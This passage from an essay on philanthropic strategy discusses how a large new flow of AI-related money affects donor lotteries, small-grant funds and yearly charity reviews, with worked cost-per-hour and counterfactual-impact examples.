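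Early gifts can do damage if charities plan around money that never comes. After a new FTX-financed foundation began making grants in 2022, many people left their jobs to start AI safety projects, and the money vanished within months. A donor can limit this danger by paying for commitments a charity can easily end, such as a one-year contract instead of a long lease. Giving to global health wouldn't avoid the problem of large funders. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it too expects more money later. It accepts that extra donations there will do less good than in recent years.

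### Lottery pots, small grants and reviews in a richer field

A $200,000 lottery pot is one five-thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI this year. This matters because other funders also make grants of that size. The Transformative AI Fund now covers much of the range Shulman recommended for lotteries, and Lightcone Commons plans a grant round every three months. A winner who wants to fund the first year of an ordinary new research group therefore has more competition than the winners of 2017 did.

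She can still give each dollar more attention. Late in 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators for the year's $140 million. If each worked 1,800 hours, they had an hour for every $26,000. The winner in the earlier example spends 149 hours on $100,000, or an hour for every $670. Large grants need less scrutiny per dollar, and the investigators know far more than she does, but she has time to look into a strange proposal that they would have to set aside. If the main shortage is of evaluators, she helps fill it for a few weeks, provided she doesn't use up the existing evaluators' time by asking them for advice. If Parikh is right, the winner's time is valuable only when she notices something those evaluators haven't.

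A fund of small grants adds most when organisations are scarce. Suppose a grant of $150,000 has a 10% chance of producing an organisation that later spends $2 million from large funders and does 1.5 units of good per dollar. If the funders' next-best use of that money would do 1 unit per dollar, the grant adds 100,000 units on average, plus whatever good comes from the pilot project it pays for. If money is so plentiful that the next-best use would do only 0.5 units per dollar, the grant adds 200,000 units. If the large funders never appear, this benefit is zero. The case for using the Transformative AI Fund to prepare for new money therefore depends partly on that money arriving, though a pilot can be worth funding for its own results.

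Small gifts to the new fund could also just replace a large donor's money, if that donor decided to bring the fund up to a fixed budget. But while the fund is still trying to raise several times its seed grant, a gift of $1,000 probably increases what it can spend.

Yearly reviews have the most trouble keeping up with changes in funding. A reviewer may write in November that a group needs $400,000, but a single Anthropic employee could fill that gap by January. A review would stay useful for longer if it explained which large funders can't or won't support each organisation, because legal limits and settled policies change more slowly than bank balances.

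The new donors may also read these reviews. According to Spear's, more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Under the earlier assumptions, a reviewer who spends 100 hours has to redirect $30,000 to justify the work, and one wealthy reader could account for that whole amount. But such a reader can also pay for professional advice, so a volunteer's guide would have to contain something her advisers had missed.
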